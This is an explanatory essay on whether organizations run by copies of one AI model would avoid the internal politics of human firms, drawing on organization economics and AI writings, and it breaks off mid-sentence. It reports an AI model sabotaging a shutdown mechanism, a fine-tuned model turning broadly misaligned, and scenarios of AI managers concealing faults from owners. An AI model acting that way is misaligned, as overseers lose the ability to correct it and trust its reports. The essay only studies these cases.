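# Internal conflict in human firms and unity of purpose in organizations run by copies of one AI model

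## Why human firms pull in several directions, and what an organization of AI copies is

People in a firm want different things, and much of what managers do, such as setting budgets and designing bonus schemes, is a way to cope with that. Economists and organization theorists have studied this friction since the mid-twentieth century. Software developers now build organizations of AI agents, which are programs that run on a large language model, take on different roles, exchange messages and work toward a common goal. In some of these organizations, every agent runs on a copy of the same model. Researchers disagree about whether such organizations would have the internal conflicts of a human firm, and about whether they would be better off without such conflicts.

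Suppose a company has a new electric heater ready for the winter, and people staff both its sales and safety divisions. The sales division wants the heater in the shops by October. The safety division has seen two units overheat on the test bench and wants eight more weeks. The head of sales has promised stock to retailers and earns a bonus on the season's orders. The head of safety will be blamed if a house burns down, but will get no credit for strong Christmas sales. Both would sincerely say that they want what is best for the company. They argue, the chief executive steps in, and the company releases the heater in November and promises the safety division a longer test for next year's model.

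Now suppose that instances of one AI model do all the work in both divisions. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. All instances have the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds), but each has its own instructions and context. Some are instructed to sell heaters and others to find faults in them. None has a bonus, a career or a friend in the department. The divisions could still disagree, because two heaters overheated, the retailers are still waiting, and the instances that read the test reports may never see the retailers' letters. How much of the disagreement remains depends on what caused it in the human firm.

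### The firm as a coalition

Economic theory once treated the firm as a single actor with perfect information and one goal, profit. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, abandoned this view in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), writing that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) traces much of today's economics of the inner workings of firms to that idea. Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers, who each make demands and stay as long as the firm meets enough of them. In their account, what outsiders call the firm's goals are the terms of the bargain among these members, and the terms change as members gain or lose influence.

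Members of the coalition bargain with side payments, the concessions that hold it together. Some are money, but Cyert and March put more stress on promises about policy, because these change what the firm will do next as well as who gets what. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The longer test for next year's heater is a similar promise. It became policy to win agreement on this year's launch, without anyone deciding on the merits that next year's model needed it. A firm that sets its goals this way collects commitments that nobody has checked against one another, and a manager cannot simply direct it. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend far more time and energy on their own coalition than on the outside world.

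This kind of bargaining never ends. Contracts cannot cover every case, and members' interests and attention keep changing, according to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations. Its conditions for conflict come from an earlier book by March and Herbert Simon, *Organizations* (1958), which held that members must have something to decide jointly and must differ either in their goals or in how they perceive the situation. Differences in perception matter a good deal for AI copies because a shared goal doesn't remove them. Even if everyone at the heater company had the same goal, the divisions could clash because sales has read the order book and safety has read the test reports. Joseph and Wilson (2018) documented a similar case at Motorola, where head office and the division in charge of a new technology saw it as an opportunity, while one of the older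 units saw it as a threat.

Firms do get heaters into shops, so they must have ways of acting without agreement. Cyert and March described several, and called the result a quasi-resolution of conflict because the underlying differences remain.

The simplest way for a firm to manage conflicting goals is to split the problem up. Sales works on selling and safety works on testing, each with its own target, and each behaves sensibly given its own task. Cyert and March call this local rationality. On most days nobody has to reconcile the two tasks, and conflict arises only when something like a launch date forces a joint decision.

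A firm can also use acceptable-level rules instead of looking for the best plan. It sets a target for each goal and takes any plan that meets them all. Pitelis (2007), in *A Note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)*, connects such targets to the limits on what people in a firm can know and calculate. They cannot find the best plan, so they settle for one that is good enough. The targets also help them avoid conflict. For example, a firm might require that fewer than one heater in ten thousand fail and that 40,000 reach the shops by Christmas. Its staff then don't have to agree on how to trade sales against fires.

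Firms can also avoid confronting a conflict between two goals by attending to them at different times. They tend to deal with whichever goal has fallen below its target, then move on. *Content and process* cites studies in which firms reacted to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when a higher-priority goal was going well. The order of priority can also depend on how the firm is doing. Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines change their fleets. Safety and profit conflict in these decisions, at least in the short term, because replacing aircraft models with poor safety records costs money. They found that low profits made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems, and their explanation is that an airline already in trouble might not survive an accident.

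Spare money also eases conflict. Organizational slack is the difference between the resources a firm's coalition receives and the resources the firm needs to keep going, such as wages higher than the firm has to pay or dividends larger than shareholders would insist on. In a good year the heater company can delay the launch and still pay the sales bonus, but in a bad year it has to choose between them and the quarrel returns.

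These devices have drawbacks. *Content and process* quotes Greve as saying that sequential attention makes decisions easier but possibly worse. Obloj and Sengul (2020) found that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any given one, at least for market share, costs and exports (revenue and margins did not suffer). This is only indirect evidence that internal division weakens a firm's pursuit of a single goal, since a perfectly united organization with six goals might show the same pattern.

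The rest of the theory holds up unevenly. The review acknowledges that empirical work on how coalitions form is sparse. Research on sequential attention assumes that the firm's order of priorities is stable and uncontested, which seems inconsistent with a theory in which members contest everything. Not every important theory of the firm needs internal conflict, either. Pitelis points out that Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) has none. In her theory, managers pursue long-run profit, and the firm grows by finding uses for resources it already has. Pitelis thinks the two theories are compatible, with success and slack easing conflict in some firms without necessarily ending it. On that view, conflict is a matter of degree even among people, and a human firm in a good year may already be fairly united.

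According to Gibbons, Simon mainly studied how an organization can do tolerably well when no member can know or work out everything, while March mainly studied opposed interests. Staffing a whole company with copies of one model might remove opposed interests, but Simon's problem would remain because no single instance would have all the company's information.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call one part of this trouble the principal-agent problem, which is the loss that arises when an agent, human or not, acts for someone else but has different aims and better information. The owners of the heater company cannot watch every test. If the tester would rather go home at four, some tests will be short, and the owners may not find out until a heater causes a fire. Bonuses only partly solve the problem. A tester paid for each fault, for example, has a reason to report faults that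 aren't real. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, the economist Bengt Holmstrom looked back on 25 years of work on incentives and concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most people dislike work, whereas a designer could in principle give AI agents reward functions that leave no temptation to shirk. Monitoring them for shirking would then be unnecessary. But Hadfield and Koh also point out that a designer cannot specify a complete reward, just as an employer cannot write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what the finished system optimizes. An organization of AI copies can therefore still have principal-agent problems, both between the human owners and the model and between one copy and another. Using only copies does not close the gap between owners and model, because any difference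 between the model's aims and the owners' is present in every copy.

### What copies share and what they need not share

All instances of a model have the same weights, and with them the same trained dispositions: what the model knows, how it tends to reason, what it tends to refuse. Almost everything else can vary. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of systems that combine several AI agents, describe an agent's planning step with a formula that, slightly simplified, reads

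u = P(g, r, c)

where g is the goal, c is the context that the agent retrieves from its memory, r is the result of its reasoning about what it observes, and u is the plan that comes out. Two instances with the same weights and the same surrounding software have the same P. Nothing guarantees that they have the same g, r or c. Put "sell heaters" in for g in one instance and "find faults" in another, and the same function returns different plans. The open matter is how strongly the dispositions inside P hold the plans together when the inputs push them apart.

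| | Across instances | Across fine-tunes | At the heater company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identical | Somewhat different | One model in both divisions |
| Trained dispositions | Identical | Similar, with possible surprises | The same habits of caution and the same blind spots |
| Instructions | Can differ | Can differ | Sell heaters; find faults |
| Context and memory | Can differ | Can differ | Order book; test reports |
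| Tools and permissions | Can differ | Can differ | Can accept orders; can stop a shipment |
| Person served | Can differ | Can differ | Sales director; safety director |

A fine-tune is a version of a model trained further for a particular job. AI companies let business customers fine-tune models on the customers' own data, so a company could easily end up with a sales version and a safety version. The two versions' weights might differ only a little, but it is harder to predict how much their behaviour would differ. Narrow training for one department can change behaviour that has nothing to do with that department. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model to write security holes into code. The model did so, but it also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which it had not done before the fine-tuning.

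Even the word "copy" can mean several things. In *How to Count AIs*, a law article on who should answer for harm that AI agents cause, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note that someone who copies an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the whole conversation so far. They imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether this makes one agent or eighteen. They argue that the weights do not settle the question. For their purposes, a single agent is something with a coherent set of goals, meaning that it acts as if it were pursuing them, whether or not it is conscious. By that standard, a group of instances might be one agent, many, or a mixture.

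They also argue that copies can conflict because of what philosophers call indexical goals, a deeper cause than any difference in instructions. A goal is indexical if it is met only when the one who has it achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does. Similarly, a model that has learned to be helpful may aim to help its own user itself, rather than aim for users in general to get help. Every instance would then have the same disposition, but the sales director's instance and the safety director's instance would still work against each other. Identical dispositions produce a shared aim only if they are directed at something outside the instance, such as the good of the company or the safety of whoever buys the heater.

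There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues discuss tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the machine held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The support is weak, because the added text sounds like a death threat, and a model trained on human writing might respond to that alone. Arbel and colleagues also warn that behaviour can mislead, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one.

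Teams built from a single model are common enough that Qi and colleagues give them their own category, homogeneous teams. The agents in these teams differ mainly in their role prompts or in how the developer frames the task. In CAMEL, for example, one model plays both the user who gives orders and the assistant who carries them out. Such teams are easier to build and coordinate, and they let researchers study the effect of roles with the model held constant. But the survey counts agents with different information or different permitted actions as heterogeneous, so the heater company's two divisions would count as heterogeneous even though every worker there has the same weights. Findings about homogeneous teams may therefore leave out some of what would divide a real company of copies.

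No large company runs entirely on copies of one AI model, but Anthropic has gone some way in that direction, since its Claude models write much of its code. It is still a human firm because people run it. Claude is also a family of closely related models with different weights, so the different models are not copies of one another.

### Three parts of goal coherence

An organization can be "of one mind" in several senses. Goal coherence is how far it acts as if it had one aim. This requires members who share aims, joint decisions that are consistent, and actions that stay true to the aim, but an organization can have some of these without the others. A strict chief executive may get consistent decisions from people who share no aim, and a committee whose members all want the same thing may still decide chaotically.

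Members share an aim if each, in its own role, works for the same outcome. At the heater company, a sales instance that had read the test reports would then hold the heater back exactly when a safety instance would. One can test this by giving both instances all the documents, keeping their roles the same, and seeing whether they still disagree. If the disagreement goes away, they differed only in what they knew, but if it persists, their roles have probably given them different aims.

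Shared aims do not guarantee consistent decisions. Suppose one group of instances approves an October launch, another approves eight more weeks of testing, and a third, looking only at costs, closes the test lab in September. Each decision could be reasonable given the information that group had, even if all three groups wanted the same outcome. Human firms often make contradictory decisions and survive them, partly because they have spare resources to absorb the damage. Copies would have to avoid such contradictions or find their own way to absorb the damage.

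An organization can also make a good decision and then fail to carry it out. Everyone at the heater company may endorse a rule that no unit with an open overheating fault leaves the warehouse, but one may leave anyway because the instance that books the lorries had a deadline and classed the fault as minor. With AI, actions can be judged against both the task the owners set and the values, such as honesty, that the developers tried to train into the model. If a team of copies leaves the fault out of its report to get the heater into the shops on time, it does the task but violates those values.

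## The view that copies of one model would pursue a single goal

Some writers expect an organization of copies to act as one. In their view, conflict in human firms arises mainly because people want different things, and copies would want the same thing. The argument predates today's language models. An early version concerned emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job.

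### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. People work much better at some hours than at others. The owner of an emulation could save its state at its best hour, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. But it would mean deleting enormous numbers of workers, and a worker that cared about its own survival would rather escape, whereas members of a superorganism would accept deletion. Because emulations are cheap to copy, wages would fall until they barely covered the rent on the computers they run on. Even a modest advantage in productivity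 would then let emulations that accept deletion outbid the others for those computers.

Some people already hold views that would make them willing to be deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before. They might think this is no worse than forgetting an evening out. Others would see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. Shulman also points out that even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another. If A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C also care equally about both. This partly answers the problem of indexical goals, because it gives a selfish original a reason to make copies that are unselfish toward one another.

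Keeping the copies loyal takes more work. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives, so its owner can test some copies with psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and staff the organization only from a version that passes. Copies in different jobs would then have different experiences, and their values might diverge. Shulman proposes that members agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. The heater company could run its safety division this way, replacing the tester each morning with a fresh copy that has never met anyone in sales.

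New instances of an AI model also start fresh, but an instance that keeps notes on its earlier work carries some of its experience forward. Wiping the notes would guard against drift, but the safety division would also lose its record of which heaters had overheated.

### Why a company of copies could keep growing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) applies a similar idea to the size of firms. Large firms have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but they stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai attributes much of this cost to differences in values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any work a person can. If AGI staffed a whole company and every worker tried to do what the chief executive wanted, Dai argues, almost all of the cost caused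 by differing values would disappear, including principal-agent problems.

Dai's main example of such a cost comes from hidden information. A monopolist who knew the most each customer would pay could charge each one slightly less, and every worthwhile sale would go through. Customers won't reveal the figure because an honest answer would raise their price, so the monopolist sets one price for everyone and loses some buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make. People inside firms have similar reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate. A head of safety who needs eight weeks of testing may ask for twelve, expecting the head of sales to bargain. Two copies with the same values could ask each other and believe the answer.

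Dai wrote that, judging by output alone, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. He thought some countries might notice this, nationalize their economies under one AGI and outcompete the rest.

The argument works if the copies have the same values or all obey the same person. The second condition is not met if the sales instances obey the sales director and the safety instances obey the safety director.

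Firms of AI agents might also grow for reasons unrelated to their goals. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all its other agents, and that skills learned in one industry may carry over to another.

### A chief executive in every management post

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai sees filtered reports and cannot oversee Google's roughly 200,000 employees. Copies of the AI version could fill all 30,000 middle-management posts, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. A central version would absorb what the copies learned and send out new, specialized ones. Patel writes that such a firm would have no internal principal-agent problem and could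 be much more the product of a single mind.

Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expects the firm to need an outside check, because its internal plans could drift from what customers want. Profits and losses would provide that check, though slowly. They would do less to protect the owners. Patel warns of an "intensified principal-agent problem" between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and its outside shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. The heater company's managers, for example, might all agree fully about the overheating fault while the owners heard nothing about it.

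### The theory of teams

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out a theory of organizations without conflicting aims in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), long before anyone could build such an organization. They define a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but know different things. Thomas Marschak (2006) compares such members to "well-programmed robots" in *Organization Structure*, a survey of the field.

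Let e be the state of the world, which at the heater company includes the test results, the orders and the stock. Member i sees only part of it, a signal yᵢ. A decision rule αᵢ tells the member which action to take for each signal it might receive. The team problem is to choose all the rules in advance so as to maximize

E[ H(α₁(y₁), α₂(y₂), …, αₙ(yₙ), e) ]

where H is the payoff from everyone's actions together and E is the average over all possible states, weighted by how likely they are. A single H serves for the whole team, whereas in a human firm each member would have a different one. In terms of the earlier planning formula, a team is a set of agents with the same goal g and different contexts c.

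Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, uses an example to show how much a team can lose through ignorance alone. In a version with heaters, each heater needs one heating element and one casing, and a different instance manages the stock of each part. Each manager knows only its own stock and must decide how many parts to send to the assembly line and how many to sell as spares. Parts that reach the line without a match are wasted. Arrow proved that the best rule for every manager is to send everything up to a cap and sell the rest, and that the cap is the same for every part.

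Suppose that a finished heater earns €100, a spare part of either kind earns €20, and each stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, whatever the other is. Raising the cap x by one adds a heater only if both stocks are larger than x, but costs a sale of spares for each stock that is. At the best cap the two effects balance:

100 × (1 − x/1000)² = 40 × (1 − x/1000)

This gives a cap of 600, and the company earns €34,400 on average. If each manager knew the other's stock, they would send equal numbers and the company would earn €40,000. The company loses 14% of what it could have earned, even though the managers want exactly the same thing.

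A truthful message between the two managers would close the gap. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, showed why a manager in a human firm might send a false one. If each division keeps its own profit and head office acts on the divisions' reports, a manager may gain by misreporting. This problem does not arise in a team, whose members share a payoff. Groves also found pay rules that would make honest reporting the best policy in a firm whose divisions deal only with head office, so in principle people with separate interests could report as honestly as a team. Copies that really shared a payoff would not need such rules.

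Members of a team, then, don't hide or distort information, and the team avoids the expense of guarding against this, which is part of what economists call influence costs. Members still have to gather information, send it and use it. Thomas Marschak gives a way to calculate how long this takes. Suppose a company has to add up 1,024 figures and a member needs one second to take in each number, so that one member working alone needs 1,024 seconds. If members form a hierarchy in which each takes in two numbers and passes the sum upward, the answer is ready in 20 seconds, but the company needs 1,023 members. Departments and layers of management may therefore be useful even in an organization whose members are perfectly loyal.

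Marschak and Radner assumed that team members share a common payoff. Experiments that put copies into conflicting roles could test whether copies in different departments would share one.

### When headquarters knows what the branches know

Dai's argument is about values, but firms also leave decisions to local managers because of what those managers know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, since much of the necessary knowledge is held by people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens when AI can collect that knowledge.

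They model a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Each manager decides how much effort to put into, say, learning the neighbourhood's tastes. Owning the café encourages effort, because the manager would keep the benefit even if the deal with headquarters broke down. Central ownership allows headquarters to coordinate the cafés, which makes effort more productive. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α the fraction of that value, before coordination, that the manager could get alone. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to

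λ/6 if headquarters owns the café, and 1/6 + α/2 if the manager does.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60%.

All this assumes that headquarters can use what the manager knows. If the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, a café is worth nothing to headquarters without its manager, and local ownership is better. AI makes this less of a problem by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. It also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. In a version of the model with ten cafés and the same α, headquarters needs λ to exceed about 2.5 if it can process information from only five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can process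 information from all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their early evidence includes Mrs. Fields Cookies, a chain that used software at its headquarters in the 1980s to direct when shops mixed dough and handed out free samples. They also report that across the US private sector, the share of sales held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. This evidence comes from human firms using older technology, and they say the trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

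The chapter gives a reason to expect central control that could apply even if the copies' goals differed. It does not show that copies would share a goal, because the managers in its model still act in their own interest. It also allows that some decisions would stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI, since a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth and AI agents will meet situations that the contracts between them do not cover.

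### Objections and replies

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that shared values are worth the resources they require. Successful organisms and organizations tend to share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one. The parts of a single brain have more unified values than the members of a species, and people in a firm have more in common than people in a nation. Hanson took this as a sign that shared values are hard to maintain as a system grows. Its parts adapt to local conditions, which may change their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

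Resetting every worker to one saved state avoids that problem, but the emulation that is best at the average task may be much worse at each task than a specialist would be. There may also be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. Dai agreed that emulations face this trade-off, but thought that copies of an AGI could specialize and probably keep their values. This reply is more convincing for instances than for fine-tunes, because further training had side effects in the experiment with insecure code.

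Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman attributed to superorganisms. An emulation could agree, before anyone copied it, that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Such a deal requires much less than devotion to a group. Hanson conceded that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he saw no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

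Dai was still bothered by Hanson's remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." He asked Hanson what the other obstacles were and got no answer. One obstacle is described in the theory of teams. Suppose the sales instances plan their advertising for December because the factory plans its main production run for December, and the factory chose December because of the advertising. Both would earn more in October, but neither can gain by moving alone. Thomas Marschak notes that a team can do as well as possible only if each member's rule is the best response to the others' rules. This condition is necessary but generally not sufficient. Two copies that talk to each other should be able to agree on October, but a company with thousands of such connections may not notice all of them.

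Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry in the comments under Dai's post. He said the problem in the large companies where he had worked was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, rather than his own aims. Explaining the plan fully to everyone might take more effort than it was worth, he argued, even if everyone was loyal. Dai replied that a company of loyal workers could let each division run almost like a separate firm, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordination would be worthwhile.

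Shah answered that this would lose something markets provide, since separate firms succeed or fail on their own, while divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai proposed separate accounts for each division, so that the company could close one that lost money. Shah thought this might not help if each division had become the only supplier in its field and the company had nothing to replace it with, though he wasn't sure this would happen. By the end Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs of size. Neither measured those costs. Dai remained uncertain, and recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, which he called a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future.

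### Who welcomes this unity and who fears it

Patel mostly describes the gains to a firm of copies, which would grow faster, coordinate better and waste less of what its members know. Shulman writes that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one tested mind, and use them to enforce either a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He also suggests that war might become more tempting. People who care about their own lives would refuse to launch a first strike that destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of their own population. A superorganism could treat those deaths as routine deletion and replace its members afterwards.

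Of the benefits, Shulman was most interested in cooperation between rival powers. Two countries that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Resetting the inspectors regularly would stop them from carrying military secrets home. He hoped such arrangements could prevent a race in which emulations altered their own minds in dangerous ways to stay competitive.

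Others put more weight on the danger. A commenter under Dai's post quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts could more easily pursue secret long-term goals, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that concentrated economic power would bring political power, though they think the harm depends on how well institutions hold that power to account.

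Shah worried more about governments than companies, since he expected antitrust law to go on limiting companies. Dai was less sure the limits would last, because a country that kept its firms small might fall behind one that didn't. He accepted, though, that voters afraid of concentrated power would resist lifting them. Shah saw the main risk as a stable authoritarian regime in which the instances all obeyed a government the public could no longer control.

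## What internal politics costs human firms, and what copies could save

Dai and Shah argued about how much a large company loses to conflicting aims, but neither had figures. Economists have studied one part of this loss since the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, call it "influence costs". These are an organization's losses when members try to sway its decisions for private benefit, when they succeed, and when the organization tries to stop them.

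Milgrom and Roberts wanted to explain why one giant firm doesn't run the whole economy. In principle, a firm could buy other firms, leave them alone, and have its chief executive step in only where coordination would help. The economist Oliver Williamson called this selective intervention, and Dai proposed nearly the same thing for a company of loyal AI workers. Milgrom and Roberts argue that human firms cannot do it, because once a chief executive has the power to step in, people spend time lobbying for it to be used in their favour.

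### Why members lobby and managers listen

An employee who would find it hard to change jobs has to accept whatever managers decide later, such as a transfer or the closure of a department. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, points out that employment contracts usually do not compensate people for such decisions. Employees therefore stand to gain or lose from each decision, and they waste working hours trying to influence whoever makes it.

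Managers could ignore them. Milgrom and Roberts assume that firms do this whenever they can, but see two obstacles. One is that managers need information, and the people who have it often have a stake in the decision. The head of safety at the heater company, for example, has the test reports and would take the blame for a fire.

The other obstacle is that managers cannot bind themselves in advance. Suppose the chief executive promises to promote the most productive engineer. When the post falls vacant, the chief executive will prefer whoever looks best qualified. The engineers expect this, so they spend time improving their credentials instead of designing heaters. Extra effort can also mislead a firm if people time it well. Eric Chan, an accounting researcher, found that employees work harder shortly before a promotion decision, according to UT Austin News' *Internal Job Candidates Have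 a Leg Up* (2023). This gives them an advantage over outside candidates, including more skilled ones.

Managers also make worse decisions when people slant or withhold what they know. A manager who understands everyone's motives can sometimes correct for the slant, but the motives are often too mixed to separate. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending. Congress cannot tell how much of a request comes from concern for national security and how much from career interests or rivalry between the services.

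Lobbying can be wasteful even when it fools nobody. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, works out how hard people will try. Suppose the head of sales sets the launch date, and a test summary will give a rough idea of how many more weeks the heater needs. Before the summary comes out, the head of safety can slant it by L weeks, for example through the choice of tests. This takes time away from other work, at a cost of ½L². In simpler notation than Powell's, the head of safety will choose

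L = N × s × D × w

where N is the number of decisions that the head of safety cares about but does not control, and s is how much each one matters to the head of safety. D is how far apart the two heads' choices would be if they believed the same things about the heater, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a sensible decision-maker gives the summary. With one decision, an extra week of slant would move the launch by w weeks if nobody expected it, which is worth s × D × w to the head of safety. The head of safety keeps slanting until the next week of slant costs as much as that.

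If s is 1, D is eight weeks and w is ½, the head of safety slants the summary by four weeks. The head of sales expects this and subtracts four weeks, so the launch date is the same as it would have been with an honest summary. The head of safety still has reason to keep slanting, because the head of sales would subtract four weeks from an honest summary too.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the heater company has €100 million to invest. Division A, which makes heaters, would turn it into €130 million, and division B, which makes fans, would turn it into €110 million. Smaller investments would earn the same percentage returns. The manager who wins the money also gets a larger staff and better career prospects. Each manager can spend €8 million of the company's money on lobbying, through staff time and consultants' reports. B's manager lobbies hoping to change headquarters' mind, and A's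 manager lobbies because B might otherwise get the money.

| How the company decides | Return (€ million) | Lobbying (€ million) | Net (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers lobby and A wins | 130 | 16 | 114 |
| Both managers lobby and B wins | 110 | 16 | 94 |
| Headquarters fixes an even split in advance | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Members want only the company's return | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Even if headquarters always chose the better division, the company would gain by promising an even split and refusing to discuss it. The even split costs €10 million, because half the money goes to the worse division, but it saves €16 million in lobbying.

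The rule makes sense only because B is nearly as good as A. If B returned less than €98 million, an even split would bring in less than €114 million, and headquarters should keep its freedom to choose and put up with the lobbying. This fits Milgrom's advice to limit managers' discretion mainly where a decision matters a great deal to the employees and little to the organization.

Members who wanted only the company's return would put everything into A. They would beat the human firm by €16 million if it allowed lobbying, but by only €10 million if it had adopted the rule. The smaller figure is a fairer estimate of what copies could save, since human firms have had a long time to find such rules. An outsider would see no lobbying at the firm with the even split, though its budget would look rather unwise.

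### Rigid rules, closed doors and flat pay

Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describe three ways firms can discourage lobbying. Firms can limit who takes part in a decision and who can reach the people making it. They can change the criteria for decisions to favour people who do their present jobs well. They can also use financial incentives, but in the paper's model an efficient firm uses these last, after it has changed its procedures and criteria.

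In their 1990 chapter, Milgrom and Roberts use this reasoning to explain several practices of Japanese firms. These firms gave key employees jobs for life, paid people of the same age similar wages and promoted largely by seniority. Employees therefore had little to gain from swaying decisions about investment or promotion, so the firms could safely consult them widely. Similarly, some universities make each school live on its own revenue. Professors still complain that another school has lighter teaching loads, but they have less to gain from it because the university cannot easily move money between schools.

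All these remedies have drawbacks, which Milgrom and Roberts count as a third kind of influence cost. Promotion by seniority puts less able people into important jobs. A manager who refuses to hear from employees also misses useful information.

A firm can also reduce lobbying by selling a unit. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argue that people lobby more when their unit is in decline and layoffs are likely. They think this helps explain why firms tend to sell units that are doing badly. A declining division can ask headquarters for help, which it can't do once it is an independent firm.

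Buying a firm can expose it to the buyer's internal politics. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, bought Houston Oil and Minerals and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone." Within a year, Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its explorationists and 19% of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that Tenneco's executives saw a chance to cut pay, or that employees elsewhere in the company wanted the same bonuses. They infer this lobbying from the outcome and do not document it, so the case illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

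The cost of internal politics also depends on how authority is divided. Suppose there are two decisions, the launch date and the advertising, with the same stakes and disagreement as before. If the head of sales controls both, then under Powell's formula the head of safety slants the evidence by eight weeks, at a cost of 32. If each head controls one, both slant it by four weeks, at a cost of 8 each and 16 in all. According to a history Powell cites, IBM's personal computer division lost much of its independence in 1984, and its head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters on internal politics and getting decisions approved.

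In Powell's analysis, firms should not always divide control. When one manager has far more at stake, or when the decisions need to fit together, it is often best to give one manager control and add rigid rules. The bureaucracy of large firms may therefore be partly a defence against lobbying.

### Evidence from conglomerates

Outsiders rarely see lobbying inside a firm, so economists have looked for its effects in conglomerates, which have divisions in several industries. The head office collects the divisions' profits and decides how much each division may invest. If politics affects these decisions, some divisions should get money that would have earned more elsewhere.

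It is not obvious why politics should have this effect, since a chief executive who had to pay a troublesome manager more could pay cash and still put the investment where it earns most. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) offers an explanation. In its model, division managers can neglect their work to improve their chances of a job elsewhere, by giving speeches and going to conferences. The manager of a weak division loses less by this, because the work there is less productive, so the chief executive has to offer something extra to keep that manager.

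An owner would mostly offer the weak division's manager cash. But the chief executive is an employee too, and would rather spend the cash on other things or report it as profit. The chief executive personally gives up less by investing extra in the weak division, because that money comes out of the strong division's budget. The strong division's manager stays because the division is still large and profitable. If both divisions were weak, moving money from one to the other would only create a second unhappy manager, so the chief executive would pay both managers in cash and invest efficiently.

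Scharfstein and Stein also derive a limit on the waste. Let g be what a division manager personally gains from an extra euro of the division's output, and f what the chief executive personally gains from it. The chief executive stops shifting money, at the latest, when

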